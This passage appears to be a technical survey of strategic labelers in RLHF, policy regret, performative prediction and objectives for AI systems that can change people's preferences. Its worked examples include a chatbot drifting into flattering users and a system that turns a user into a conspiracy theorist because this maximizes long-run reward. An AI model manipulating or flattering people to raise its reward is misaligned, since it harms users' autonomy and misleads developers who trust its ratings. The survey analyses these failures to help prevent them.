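A developer who cares about absolute error could still use a proper rule, such as squared error, to update the weights. Labelers would then report honestly, but the weights would no longer track the loss the developer cares about. Roughgarden and Schrijvers prove that with selfish experts and absolute loss, no weight-updating algorithm of this kind has vanishing average regret. The result covers all incentive-compatible updates and, under mild conditions on how reports depend on beliefs, updates that invite misreporting.

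The construction for truthful updates uses three experts. For the first eight ninths of the rounds, a cautious expert always predicts 1/2, while two confident experts always predict 0 and 1 respectively. The adversary chooses outcomes so that each confident expert is wrong half the time. All three experts have an average absolute error of 1/2 per round, but the cautious expert's squared error is only 1/4, so it gains most of the weight. In the final ninth, the cautious expert becomes certain and is always wrong, while one of the others is always right.

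The algorithm loses at least 1/2 in every round, or T/2 in total, and the best expert loses 4T/9. The regret is therefore at least T/18, or about 55,600 over a million rounds. Any strictly proper rule must favour honest uncertainty over a confident guess in this way, because otherwise an expert who believes 50% would have no reason to report it.

This worst case may be rare. In a simulation with ten experts whose accuracy changed at random, truthful updates had a total loss about 2% above the best expert's after 10,000 rounds. The standard update, which led the experts to report only 0 or 1, had a loss more than 15% above the best expert's. If the developer's loss is squared error, the conflict disappears, because the loss used to evaluate the algorithm also elicits honest reports.

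### Labelers who want a larger share

The analysis so far assumes that labelers care about their weight as a raw number. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020) object in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* that a labeler's influence depends only on their share of the total weight. Doubling everyone's weight would give nobody more influence.

A labeler who wants a larger share of the total weight can gain by misreporting, even under squared error with the update 1 − α·ℓ. Suppose 100 labelers start with equal weights, one of them believes 0.5, and the other 99 report 0. If the outcome is 1, the other 99 lose weight, so each unit of weight the labeler keeps is a larger share of the total. This makes accuracy more valuable when the outcome is 1, so the labeler's best report is above 0.5. It is about 0.55 when α = 0.2 and 0.505 when α = 0.02.

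Freeman and colleagues remove the incentive by comparing each labeler's loss with the weighted average loss. If labeler i has a share q_i and a loss ℓ_i, the new share is

q_i·(1 − α·(ℓ_i − Σ q_j·ℓ_j)).

The new shares add up to one without rescaling, so each labeler's next share is a linear function of their own loss. A labeler who minimizes their expected loss therefore also maximizes their expected share. With k labelers, the regret over T rounds is at most 2√(T·ln k). If the learner sees only one labeler's report per round, a truthful version has regret of order T^(2/3), compared with √T for standard methods that ignore incentives.

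Freeman and colleagues tested the truthful update on forecasts of 267 American football games, where it performed almost identically to the ordinary update. Both did worse than Hedge, which can have regret of order ln k under squared error because the loss is curved. Every algorithm received the same forecasts, so the test shows that the truthful update loses little accuracy, but not how forecasters respond to it. They leave open whether a truthful algorithm can match Hedge's rate.

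These guarantees apply to short-sighted labelers, who care only about their share in the next round. A labeler who also cares about later rounds can sometimes gain by misreporting, though the gains in Freeman and colleagues' examples are tiny. *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) gave the first algorithm that has sublinear regret and makes honesty strictly optimal for forward-looking experts.

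Before each round, their algorithm holds a lottery for every past round. Each lottery draws one expert at random and gives that expert a penalty point with probability 1/2 + ℓ/4, where ℓ is the expert's loss in that past round. The algorithm then follows the expert with the fewest points, using a small random adjustment to break ties. Reporting honestly minimizes an expert's expected chance of a penalty point, which can only help the expert be chosen in any future round.

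The algorithm learns more slowly because each past round yields a lottery for only one of the k experts, so telling two experts apart takes about k times as many rounds. Its regret is of order √(kT), up to a factor of log T, compared with √(T·ln k) in Freeman and colleagues' bound. For 100 experts, √k is 10 and √(ln k) is about 2.1. Komiyama and colleagues suspect that the factor of √k is unavoidable if forward-looking experts are to report truthfully, but they have no proof. If the algorithm sees only one report per round, its regret is of order T^(2/3)·k^(1/3), again up to a factor of log T.

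The theorem also assumes that each expert believes outcomes and other experts' reports are independent across rounds. This is hard to reconcile with iterative RLHF, where the labels from one round affect the responses that people judge in the next. A labeler may also expect other labelers to react to earlier reports.

### Hao and Duan's mechanism

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, apply the squared-error update to iterative RLHF. There are k labelers, who all start with a weight of 1. Each round has five steps:

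1. The current policy writes pairs of responses to a batch of prompts.
2. For each pair, every labeler reports a probability that the first response is the better one.
3. The developer takes the weighted average of the reports and trains the next policy on it with DPO.
4. The developer deploys that policy and learns from customers' experience which response in each pair was really preferred.
5. The developer multiplies each labeler's weight by 1 − α·(the labeler's mean squared error over the batch).

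Regret is the squared error of the weighted average minus that of the best single labeler, summed over the rounds. It measures the accuracy of the combined labels, not how well DPO then turns them into a policy.

The penalty for exaggerating compounds because each round multiplies the weight left from the last. With α = 0.1 and one prompt per round, the labeler who believes 0.7 expects to keep 97.9% of their weight after an honest report and 97.5% after reporting 0.9. If similar prompts come up for 100 rounds, a labeler who always exaggerates can expect to end with about two thirds of the weight they would have had by reporting honestly.

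Hao and Duan compare this with two simpler ways to combine reports. Suppose one of five labelers is always certain of the right answer and the other four are always certain of the wrong one. A plain average puts 80% on the wrong answer, for a squared error of 0.64 per round. The median puts 100% on the wrong answer, for an error of 1. The best labeler has no error, so the regret over T rounds is 0.64T for the average and T for the median.

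The proof of their own bound follows the total weight of all labelers. It falls quickly whenever the labelers with most of the weight are wrong, but it can never fall below the weight of the best labeler. Comparing the two gives a regret of at most ln(k)/α + 9αT/8. The best step size is (2/3)·√(2·ln(k)/T), and the bound becomes

3√(T·ln(k)/2).

In the example with five labelers, this is about 85 after 1,000 rounds, compared with 640 for the average and 1,000 for the median.

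At a realistic training pace, the guarantee takes years to become useful. With ten labelers and weekly rounds, the regret bound after a year is about 23. A developer who ignored the labelers and predicted 50% for every pair would have regret of at most 13. The guarantee becomes better than that strategy's only after 166 weeks. Larger batches don't change this, because the bound depends on the number of rounds, not the number of prompts in each.

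### What the mechanism takes for granted

The mechanism requires the developer to learn, after every round, which response was truly preferred. That is plausible for a traffic forecast but much less so for a poem or a piece of advice. Customers' ratings could substitute for the true preference, but customers make mistakes. If they rate a flattering answer highly before checking it, labelers gain weight by predicting the high rating. If the developer can learn the right answer for every pair, it is unclear why the labels are still needed, except to save time.

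The developer can't use the labelers' consensus as a substitute for the missing truth. Crowdsourcing platforms often estimate a worker's reliability from their agreement with the others. Suppose five workers each start with an estimated reliability of 70%, and four of them choose the same answer. The standard calculation gives the fifth worker a 98.6% chance of being right if they agree and a 7.3% chance if they disagree, so a worker who wants a good reputation should follow the majority regardless of what they believe.

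Hao and Duan assume that a labeler's own preference equals their belief about what customers will prefer. In practice the two can differ. A labeler who likes brief answers, but knows that most customers want detail, gains the most weight by predicting detail. The mechanism therefore encourages honesty only about forecasts of other people's preferences, and labelers with unusual tastes have to hide them or lose influence.

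A more basic difficulty is that labelers may want a particular policy. Hao and Duan describe labelers as trying to pull the model towards their own preferences, but then assume that each one maximizes total weight. Suppose two labelers have equal weights, and one would honestly report 0.7 but wants the model trained as if the answer were 1. Reporting 1 instead moves the average by 0.15. With α = 0.02, this lowers the labeler's weight by less than 0.2% on average compared with honest reporting. In the last round the loss doesn't matter to them, because there is no later round in which to use the weight.

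The benchmark may also be too easy to match. Suppose 25 labelers are each right 70% of the time, independently, and always report 0 or 1. Each has an average squared error of 0.30. The plain average of all 25 has an error of about 0.10, because their mistakes partly cancel. A mechanism that ended up following one labeler could have zero regret and still have about three times the error of the plain average.

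### When the best labeler changes

The weights have the same long memory as exponential weights. Suppose one of two labelers is always certain over 10,000 rounds, but right in the first half and wrong in the second, while the other does the reverse. With the recommended step size of about 0.008, the first labeler has nearly all the weight after 5,000 rounds, and the second needs another 5,000 to catch up.

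The mechanism's total squared error is then about 4,870. Either labeler alone would have had an error of 5,000, so the mechanism's static regret is negative. A benchmark that switched labelers at the right time would have had no error, so the mechanism's dynamic regret is about 4,870.

Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, argue that a better labeler overtakes quickly, however the old favourite built up its lead. If Δ is the difference between their expected squared errors, overtaking takes at most about

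ln(ratio of their weights)/(αΔ)

rounds. They treat this as order √T/Δ for a fixed number of labelers, which is correct only if the ratio stays bounded. A developer can ensure that for a newcomer by choosing the newcomer's starting weight. For labelers who have been there all along, the logarithm of the ratio grows with every round of the old favourite's lead, and so does the delay.

Adding fixed share, which adds a small, equal part of the total to every weight, would shorten the memory. With a share of 0.001, the second labeler would catch up in fewer than 1,000 rounds. Honesty would still maximize a labeler's expected weight, because the new weight would still be a linear function of the labeler's own squared error. Hao and Duan don't analyse this variant.

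### The 2026 crowdsourcing version

The newer paper addresses the lack of ground truth by choosing tasks that have correct answers. Workers judge which of two statements about traffic or radio channels is correct, and the platform checks the answer later. For traffic in California, the platform could use delayed data from nearly 40,000 road sensors. This makes the mechanism more realistic, but because the workers now report facts, the results are less informative about labels that express values.

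If each check is wrong with probability ε, honesty is no longer exactly optimal. A worker who believes b does best to report (1 − 2ε)·b + ε, which is 0.66 when b = 0.7 and ε = 0.1. This distortion is small, but noisy checks can also add as much as 2ε to the regret in every round, so with 5% of checks wrong, the bound on average regret never falls below 0.1.

Hao and Duan also propose a version that asks only one worker per round, chosen with probability proportional to the worker's weight. They state a regret bound of 2√(7Tk·ln k), but the algorithm cannot achieve it in general. Each weight consists of a fixed floor plus a part that shrinks whenever the worker's report is less than perfect. If even the best worker makes errors, that part eventually becomes negligible for everyone. The weights are then nearly equal, so the algorithm chooses workers almost uniformly at random.

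For example, suppose the best of five workers always puts 70% on the right answer, and the other four always put 30% on it. With the recommended settings for a million rounds, the choice of worker is nearly uniform after about half a million rounds. The regret exceeds 150,000, while the stated bound is about 15,000. The mistake is in the last steps of the proof, which use an inequality that requires the floor to be at least 1/2 but give the condition as at most 1/2. The paper's simulation would not have revealed the problem, because it ran for only 2,500 rounds and its best worker was almost always right.

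In another experiment, Hao and Duan fine-tuned GPT-2 to recognize whether radio channels were in use. Over 20 rounds, their mechanism for full feedback did better than all the alternatives they tried. The "workers" were radio receivers with different levels of noise, so it remains untested whether human labelers would understand the incentives and respond to them.

### Labelers who care about the policy

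*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies labelers who each want the trained policy to score well under their own reward function. The developer wants the policy with the highest average reward across labelers, and there is no external ground truth to settle their disagreements. A training method is strategyproof if no labeler can ever get a policy they like better by misreporting their preferences.

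Existing RLHF methods are not strategyproof, and a single strategic labeler can make the result arbitrarily bad for the group. Suppose a developer fits a separate reward function to each of ten labelers and averages them. Nine prefer response *a* to response *b* by a margin of 1, and the tenth prefers *b* by 1. If all ten report honestly, *a* leads by 0.8 on average. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an honest tenth labeler would choose *b* in 73% of comparisons. If this labeler instead chooses *b* almost every time, their fitted margin can reach 10, and *b* then leads by 0.1.

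Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k labelers, no strategyproof method can guarantee an approximation ratio above 1/k. This ratio is the average reward of the method's policy divided by the highest average reward that any policy could achieve.

For example, a method that obeys one labeler and ignores the rest is strategyproof, since the chosen labeler has no reason to lie and the others have no influence. Suppose each of ten labelers gives a reward of 1 to a different favourite response, 0.99 to the same compromise, and 0 to everything else. The method returns the chosen labeler's favourite, which has an average reward of 0.1. The compromise would have averaged 0.99, so the ratio is about 1/10.

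The limit is related to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory. If voters may rank the candidates in any order and at least three candidates can win, every deterministic voting rule either lets some voter gain by lying or makes one voter a dictator. In RLHF, the candidates are policies and the comparisons are a kind of ballot. The theorem doesn't carry over directly, because reward functions built from a few features allow only some rankings of the policies. Kleine Buening and colleagues also quantify how much average reward a strategyproof method may have to give up.

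### The pessimistic median

Restricting preferences further can help. If labelers are choosing a single number and each wants it as close as possible to their own ideal, the median of the reports is strategyproof. Suppose three labelers want 1, 2 and 6. If the third claims to want 100, the average rises from 3 to 34.3, but the median stays at 2. The third labeler can move the median only by reporting less than 2, which makes the result worse for them.

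This doesn't conflict with Hao and Duan's 2024 finding that using the median gives labelers a reason to lie. Each labeler in their model wants the developer to select his or her report, so labelers try to guess what everyone else will say, and any number can become the common answer.

Kleine Buening and colleagues use the median in a method called Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum-likelihood estimates). The method fits reward weights to each labeler's comparisons and computes a range of plausible values around each fit. It then takes the median across labelers separately for each feature and chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable plausible median. The method is approximately strategyproof, meaning a labeler can gain only a little by lying, and this possible gain shrinks as each labeler provides more comparisons.

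The guarantee assumes that rewards are weighted sums of known features and that the comparisons cover the kinds of responses a good policy would give. Taking the median weight for each feature separately can also let labelers gain by misreporting when features compete. Suppose three labelers give brevity and detail the weights (1, 1), (0, 3) and (4, 3). The medians are 1 for brevity and 3 for detail. If the policy has to divide its effort in proportion to the medians, it emphasizes detail three times as much as brevity, although the first labeler wants equal emphasis. By claiming a weight of 3 for brevity, this labeler changes the medians to (3, 3) and gets that balance. The problem doesn't arise if a policy can adjust each feature without affecting the others.

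A KL penalty can restore the incentive to misreport even then, because the policy's response depends on the size of each median weight as well as its sign. A labeler whose weight is the median can strengthen that response by exaggerating, but only until the median reaches the next labeler's weight.

With suitable coverage, the method approaches the best policy as the number of labelers and comparisons increases, provided the median labeler is representative of the average. If 60% of people give a feature a weight of 1 and the other 40% give it −3, the median is 1 but the average is −0.6. The method would then favour a feature that reduces average reward, and recruiting more labelers from the same population would not help.

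### Why the two results are compatible

The 1/k limit doesn't contradict Hao and Duan's result, which combines honest reports with vanishing average regret, because the two results concern different questions.

| | Hao and Duan | Kleine Buening and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What labelers want | A high total weight | A policy that suits their own tastes |
| What the developer can check | The right answer, after every round | Nothing beyond the labels |
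| Benchmark | The most accurate single labeler | The policy with the highest average reward |

In Hao and Duan's model, a labeler with unusual preferences has no reason to impose them on anyone, and the developer can expose a false forecast in the next round. Without a way to check reports, the developer cannot tell a lie from a sincere minority opinion. If labelers care about the policy, even a perfect check may not stop them from misreporting, because they may accept a lower weight in exchange for a result they prefer.

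The benchmarks also differ, because a mechanism can predict what the majority prefers as well as the most accurate forecaster and still choose a policy with a low average reward. This can happen, for example, if the majority barely prefers that policy and everyone else strongly dislikes it.

### Paying for honest reports

Payments can get around the 1/k limit if labelers are willing to trade money against the policy they want. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism chooses the option with the highest total reported value, then charges each labeler the amount by which their report made everyone else worse off.

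Suppose one labeler would pay $5 to have response *a* instead of *b*, and two others would pay $3 and $4 to have *b*. Response *b* wins by $7 to $5. Without the $3 labeler, *a* would have won by $5 to $4, so that labeler pays the difference of $1. By the same reasoning, the $4 labeler pays $2. The labeler who wanted *a* pays nothing. If that labeler had claimed a value of $8, *a* would have won, but they would have paid $7 for something worth $5 to them.

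The rule also works for a policy trained with a KL penalty. The developer subtracts the penalty from the total reported value, and honesty remains optimal because the penalty doesn't depend on what anyone reports. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a generalization of VCG payments for a setting where several groups each report a reward model. It analyzes a single training run, not a sequence of rounds.

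VCG is harder to use when people don't know how much they value a response until they have used it. Kandasamy, Gonzalez and colleagues (2023) analyse this problem for markets such as cloud computing in *VCG Mechanism Design with Unknown Agent Values under Stochastic Bandit Feedback*. They measure regret for total welfare, for the participants and for the seller. For any truthful mechanism in their setting, at least one of the three must grow at least as fast as T^(2/3), and their algorithm essentially achieves that rate. Over a million rounds, T^(2/3) is ten times as large as √T.

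The rate is slow for much the same reason as with Borda winners. The mechanism needs many rounds of exploration that no report can influence, both to find good options and to estimate prices.

VCG also has practical problems. Labelers expect to earn money, so a developer would have to pay them a fixed fee first and deduct the charges from it. Hao and Duan consider such billing hard to implement. Labelers can also collude. If two people who want *a* each claim a value of $100, *a* would still win without either of them, so neither pays anything. Roughgarden and Schrijvers's proper scoring rules don't have this weakness as long as labelers care only about their weights, since no group can raise its total expected weight by lying.

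When the developer can check the answers, a simpler scheme is to pay labelers for accuracy. Suppose a labeler's pay is reduced by $M times the squared error of their report, and they gain $g for each unit by which they push the report in the direction they favour. Shifting the report by x then gains them g·x but adds M·x² to their expected penalty, so the best shift is g/(2M). If g is $1 and M is $5, the labeler misreports by 0.1. Doubling M halves the misreport, but to choose M, the developer has to know roughly how much labelers care about the policy.

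## Preferences that respond to the model

A chatbot that millions of people use may well change their preferences, whereas a model doesn't change the preferences of labelers who misreport. Suppose the chatbot can answer with flattery or candour, and a user's rating depends on which kind of answer they received last time.

| Previous answer | Rating for flattery now | Rating for candour now |
|---|---|---|
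| Flattery | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Candour | 0.8 | 0.9 |

A chatbot that always flatters earns 0.6 per round. If it had always been candid, it would have earned 0.9 per round, or 300,000 more over a million rounds. Its static regret is still zero, because static regret compares the 0.6 with the 0.5 that users who are used to flattery would give candour.

An ordinary learner can easily end up flattering everyone. Users who were last flattered rate flattery 0.1 higher than candour, and other users rate it 0.1 lower. If the learner starts by flattering more than half the time, flattery gets the higher average rating, so the learner flatters more and the gap in ratings grows.

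### Policy regret

To count how people would have reacted to a different policy, the loss has to depend on the whole history of choices. Let ℓ_t(x_1, …, x_t) be the loss in round t after the choices x_1 to x_t. Arora and colleagues define policy regret as

Σ ℓ_t(x_1, …, x_t) − min_u Σ ℓ_t(u, …, u), with both sums running from t = 1 to T.

If the learner randomizes, the first sum is an expected value. Static regret instead uses ℓ_t(x_1, …, x_(t−1), u) in the second sum, so the two definitions agree if the adversary is oblivious.

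A learner can lower its static regret by making the alternatives score badly. Suppose one response annoys users so much that they give the next response the lowest rating, whatever it is. A chatbot that repeats the annoying response has almost no static regret, because every alternative would have scored just as badly.

Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, prove that against some adversaries a learner with low policy regret must have high static regret, and vice versa. Suppose a learner chooses between two responses, and users like an occasional change but dislike inconsistency. They give 1/2 to a third identical response in a row, 3/4 to a change after two identical ones, and 0 to anything that follows two different ones. A learner that never changes earns 1/2 per round, the highest average possible, because a change gains 1/4 but the next response then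 loses 1/2. Its static regret is still T/4, since in each round the other response would have earned 3/4.

The paper's own sketch gives a change of response a payoff of 1. A learner could then use each response twice in turn, average 1/2 per round and have no regret of either kind. Setting the payoff for a change between 1/2 and 1 prevents this.

The paper also shows that the conflict disappears if both sides pursue their own interests with stable no-regret algorithms. An algorithm is stable if changing its last few observations barely changes its strategy. Exponential weights and EXP3 are stable, but the users in the flattery example aren't, because their ratings depend heavily on the latest answer.

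### How long the adversary remembers

No bandit algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret against an adversary with unlimited memory. The proof by Arora and colleagues uses only the learner's first choice. Suppose the learner chooses response *a* first with probability p. The adversary sets every later loss to 1 if the learner starts with *a*, and to 0 otherwise. The learner's expected loss is p(T − 1), while always choosing any other response would have given zero loss. With two responses, the adversary can let *a* be the more likely first choice, so p is at least 1/2 and policy regret grows linearly with T. Static regret is zero, because after the first round every response has the same loss.

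A user who permanently stops trusting a chatbot after one answer behaves like this adversary. The learner can only find out which first move is safe by trying one, and it can't recover if it chooses wrong.

Sublinear policy regret is possible if the loss depends only on the current response and the m before it. The learner divides the rounds into blocks of length τ > m and repeats one response throughout each block. An ordinary bandit algorithm treats each block as a single round, choosing the response and then receiving the block's average loss. Responses from earlier blocks can affect only the first m rounds of a block, so they change its total loss by at most m.

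If the bandit algorithm has static regret R(n) over n rounds, the policy regret is at most

τ·R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

When R grows like T^q, the best block length gives a rate of T^(1/(2−q)), so a √T rate becomes T^(2/3). Arora, Dinitz and colleagues cite a proof that bandit algorithms cannot improve on T^(2/3) in general.

Blocks solve the problem in the flattery example. Over 74 rounds, flattery averages about 0.60 and candour at least 0.89, regardless of earlier responses, so the learner's feedback now favours candour. But the guarantee weakens quickly as memory lengthens. The table gives the bound for EXP3 with two responses and a million rounds, using the best block length for each m.

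| Memory m | Block length | Bound on policy regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74 | 40,000 |
| 100 | 1,600 | 189,000 |
| 1,000 | 7,400 | 411,000 |

With a memory of 1,000 rounds, the bound no longer rules out flattering everyone for ever, which has a policy regret of 300,000.

### Faster learning in Markov games

A learner can do better if people react to it according to a fixed rule that it can learn. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) studies repeated episodes in which the actions of a learner and an adversary change a hidden state. An episode could be a conversation, with the user as the adversary and the user's mood as the hidden state. The adversary's behaviour in each episode depends on the learner's last m policies through a fixed rule.

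The learner keeps a set of models that fit the data so far, picks the most optimistic, and deploys the best policy for it. It discards the first m − 1 episodes while the adversary adjusts, then collects data. It stops using the policy when the data are inconsistent with the chosen model or when it reaches an episode limit, which is twice the previous limit. The learner changes policy rarely, so it discards little data. The policy regret over T episodes grows as √T, up to logarithmic factors, and Arora proves that no algorithm can improve on this dependence.

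This is consistent with the T^(2/3) limit, which applies when the adversary can change its losses arbitrarily over time. The faster rate requires the adversary to follow a fixed rule and its behaviour to vary smoothly with the learner's policy. It also requires that observations reveal enough about the hidden state and that the true model is among the candidates. Arora also extends the result to memory that fades geometrically without ever reaching zero.

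The bound is far too large for language models. For a problem with finitely many states, its complexity measure includes the square of the number of states, multiplied by each side's numbers of actions and possible observations. With ten of each, this is a million even in the most favourable case for the observations, and the bound then exceeds the largest possible regret over a million episodes.

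*Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (2026) and *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (2026) study Markov games in which the learner can't see the opponent's actions. Both use a benchmark based on the value of the game at equilibrium instead of measuring policy regret.

### Whether people have bounded memory

Some of a chatbot's effects on its users probably fade. If each answer shifts a user's expectations 1% of the way towards a new level, the effect of any one answer halves every 69 rounds. Other effects may be permanent. A user who learns that the chatbot gave false medical advice may never trust it again, and someone who has learned a skill from it will judge later explanations differently.

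Even short memories can have lasting effects when both sides react to each other. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, object to assuming bounded memory for this reason. Suppose a user and a chatbot each copy the tone of the other's previous message. Each remembers only one message, but a single curt reply can make the rest of the conversation curt.

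Liu and colleagues propose a benchmark that can react to the history. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Players who minimize static regret end up defecting and earn 0.2 per round in the paper's example. If both play tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other's last move, they earn 0.6. Tit-for-tat has linear static regret because it passes up the gain from defecting in every round, but its regret against the new benchmark is sublinear. Sublinear regret requires limits on the memory of both sides and on how much the benchmark changes over time.

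Memory may also be bounded but too long for the bound to help. If a developer retrains weekly and users take a year to get used to a new style, the memory length m is about 52. Each block has to last more than a year, so a decade of training provides fewer than ten comparisons.

A developer could save time by giving separate groups of users different policies for a year, then comparing the groups' ratings at the end. This directly estimates how people respond to each policy, but it works for only a few policies at once, and only if the groups don't influence each other.

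### Stable and optimal models

A related theory in machine learning asks what happens when a prediction changes the outcome it predicts. A bank that considers an applicant risky charges a higher interest rate, for example, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative and distinguish two goals. Let L(π′, π) be the expected loss of model π′ on the data that people produce when the developer deploys model π. Then π is

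- performatively stable if L(π, π) ≤ L(π′, π) for every π′
- performatively optimal if L(π, π) ≤ L(π′, π′) for every π′.

A stable model stays the same when it is retrained on the data it produces. Stability therefore corresponds to zero static regret, and optimality corresponds to zero policy regret.

In the opening example, always flattering and always being candid are both stable, but only candour is optimal. Always flattering has the lowest average rating of any policy. A developer who retrained the flattering chatbot and got the same chatbot back could wrongly conclude that training had succeeded.

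A KL penalty changes which policies are stable. Suppose the reference model flatters half the time. If the penalty's weight β is above 0.05, the only stable policy also flatters half the time, and it earns 0.70 per round. Below 0.05, two more stable policies appear. At β = 0.02, one flatters 99.3% of the time and the other 0.7%. A strong penalty keeps the chatbot from sliding into flattery, but also from earning 0.9 per round.

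If people respond only weakly to the model, the difference between the two goals is small. Perdomo and colleagues prove that when the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the data change little with the model, repeated retraining converges to a stable model close to the optimal ones.

### Why no-regret learning leads to stability

Without such assumptions, a stable model may not exist. Suppose users tire of whatever they get, so that they want a level of detail of 0 when the chatbot's level is above 1/2, and 1 otherwise. The loss is the squared distance from what they want. A developer who retrains on only the latest data alternates between 0 and 1 forever and has a loss of 1 in every round. A developer who retrains on all past data settles near 1/2, where the loss is about 1/4, the lowest possible. Discarding old data helps a developer keep up with preferences that change for outside reasons,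 but here it makes the developer keep reacting to changes that the model's own updates caused.

Farina and Perdomo (2026) show in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* that this is an instance of a general result. Suppose a deterministic learner deploys models π_1, …, π_T, and its static regret on the resulting data is at most Regret_T. A mixture that picks one of these models at random for each prediction is then stable to within Regret_T/T, on average over the random data, meaning that no single model would do better by more than that amount on the data the mixture produces.

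The theorem holds however people respond to the model, because a regret bound for an adversary that reacts to the learner also covers data that depend on the deployed model. The difference in expected loss between the mixture and any fixed model is then the learner's average regret against that model, plus random errors that average to zero. If the losses are convex, the mixture is stable to within 1.5·GD/√T after T rounds of gradient descent, where G is the largest gradient norm and D is the diameter of the set of models. If G and D are both 1, this is 0.015 after 10,000 rounds.

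Farina and Perdomo extend the result to data that depend on the whole history of deployed models. This is consistent with the impossibility result for unlimited memory because stability compares models only on the data that actually came in, not on what people would have said if the developer had deployed something else. The theorem therefore needs no limit on memory, but it also cannot rule out the flattering chatbot. The paper cites worst cases in which stable solutions have the highest performative risk of any model, meaning the highest loss on the data they bring about.

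In RLHF, the theorem applies most directly to the reward model, because we can check how well any candidate reward model would have predicted each new comparison. Low regret means the deployed reward models predicted people's choices about as well as the best single candidate would have. If the policy has taught people to like flattery, an accurate reward model will score flattery highly.

Reaching stability can also take many deployments. In the same example, the bound for gradient descent is 22,500 models to get within 0.01 of stability. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives a method that needs about d·log(1/ε) deployments for models with d parameters and an error of ε, and proves that this is nearly the minimum when ε is small. With 100 parameters and ε = 0.01, that is about 460 deployments before constants and logarithmic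 factors, or nearly nine years of weekly releases.

### When the better outcome is manipulation

In the opening example, candour has lower policy regret than flattery only because candid answers lead to higher ratings later. If flattered users became the more generous raters, flattery would have the lower policy regret.

A forecasting example from Perdomo and colleagues shows how an optimal model can reduce its error by influencing the outcome it predicts. Suppose a forecaster announces a probability of 0.5 + θ for an event, and the announcement changes the true probability to 0.7 + 0.2θ. The stable forecast is 75%, which matches the true probability once people have reacted. But the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 83%, which raises the true probability only to 77%. This forecast overstates the probability, but its expected error is lower because the exaggeration makes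 the event easier to predict.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study what a system should aim for when it can change people's preferences. They extend the Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent whose actions change the state of the world. In their extension, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, an action can also change the person's cognitive state, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, so an action can be good under one and bad under another.

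In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob initially objects, and the first exposure has a reward of −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who gives each later exposure a reward of 100. Over three or more steps, the system gets the most total reward by always showing him conspiracy theories. Leaving him alone has zero static regret, because Bob prefers it at each step, but its policy regret grows in proportion to the number of steps. A learner that minimized policy regret would therefore turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

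We can't tell from the reward functions alone whether this is wrong. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers could describe a change most people would welcome, such as learning to enjoy something worthwhile. To call one system aligned and the other manipulative, someone has to judge which preferences should have authority.

### Why assuming fixed preferences doesn't avoid the problem

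Training methods that assume fixed preferences make this judgement implicitly. A recommender system trained to maximize clicks over time counts each click according to the user's preferences at that moment, so it can get more clicks by changing those preferences. Dynamic regret relies on current preferences in the same way.

A developer could instead learn a person's reward function once and optimize it for a long time. The system then has no reason to make later preferences easier to satisfy, but it may prevent people from changing their minds. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that keeps encouraging a user's unhealthy thought patterns because the user once approved of them. Retraining may not help, because a user whom the system has kept from changing will express the same preferences again.

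Optimizing the original preferences can also change them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that serves his initial ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one even after he comes to hate it.

Changing how far ahead the system plans does not reliably remove the incentive either. In the conspiracy example, influence is worthwhile only if the system looks at least three steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove that, for a simple class of problems with an irreversible change, a system with a sufficiently long horizon will always favour influence if influence raises the long-run average reward. But a short horizon can be worse in other cases. Clickbait gets an immediate click but reduces trust later, so only a system that looks ahead has a reason to avoid it.

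### Eight candidate objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, most of which resemble something in earlier research.

| Objective | Preferences that count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | Can reward making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores earlier objections to influence |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in old preferences or leave the person unhappy |
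| Natural-shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | Doesn't help people improve on that path, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, but the system may not alter how they develop | Often permits little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Can still reward quick influence, and makes the system less capable |
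| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose it, and pursuing it can still change people for the worse |
| ParetoUD | All those the person could come to have | May permit only inaction |

Standard RLHF for language models has been compared to final or myopic reward. A labeler judges a response after reading it, so flattery, an authoritative tone, the omission of awkward facts, or anything else that persuades the labeler can raise the score.

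ParetoUD, their own proposal, limits the system to "unambiguously desirable" policies, which every reward function the person could come to have rates at least as highly as doing nothing. From these, the system picks a policy that no other beats under one reward function without doing worse under another. This protects every possible version of the person from being worse off than without the system. But it also lets any version rule out a policy, so in the conspiracy example the system can only leave Bob alone.

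The analysis assumes that the designer knows all the reward functions and how they change, and that "doing nothing" is well defined. Neither assumption holds for real systems. The examples are also tiny, so they prove that each objective can fail but don't measure how often it would. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic that acceptable compromises exist, because people with no theory of which preferences count still regularly help friends whose preferences change.

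### When the policy changes its own reward model

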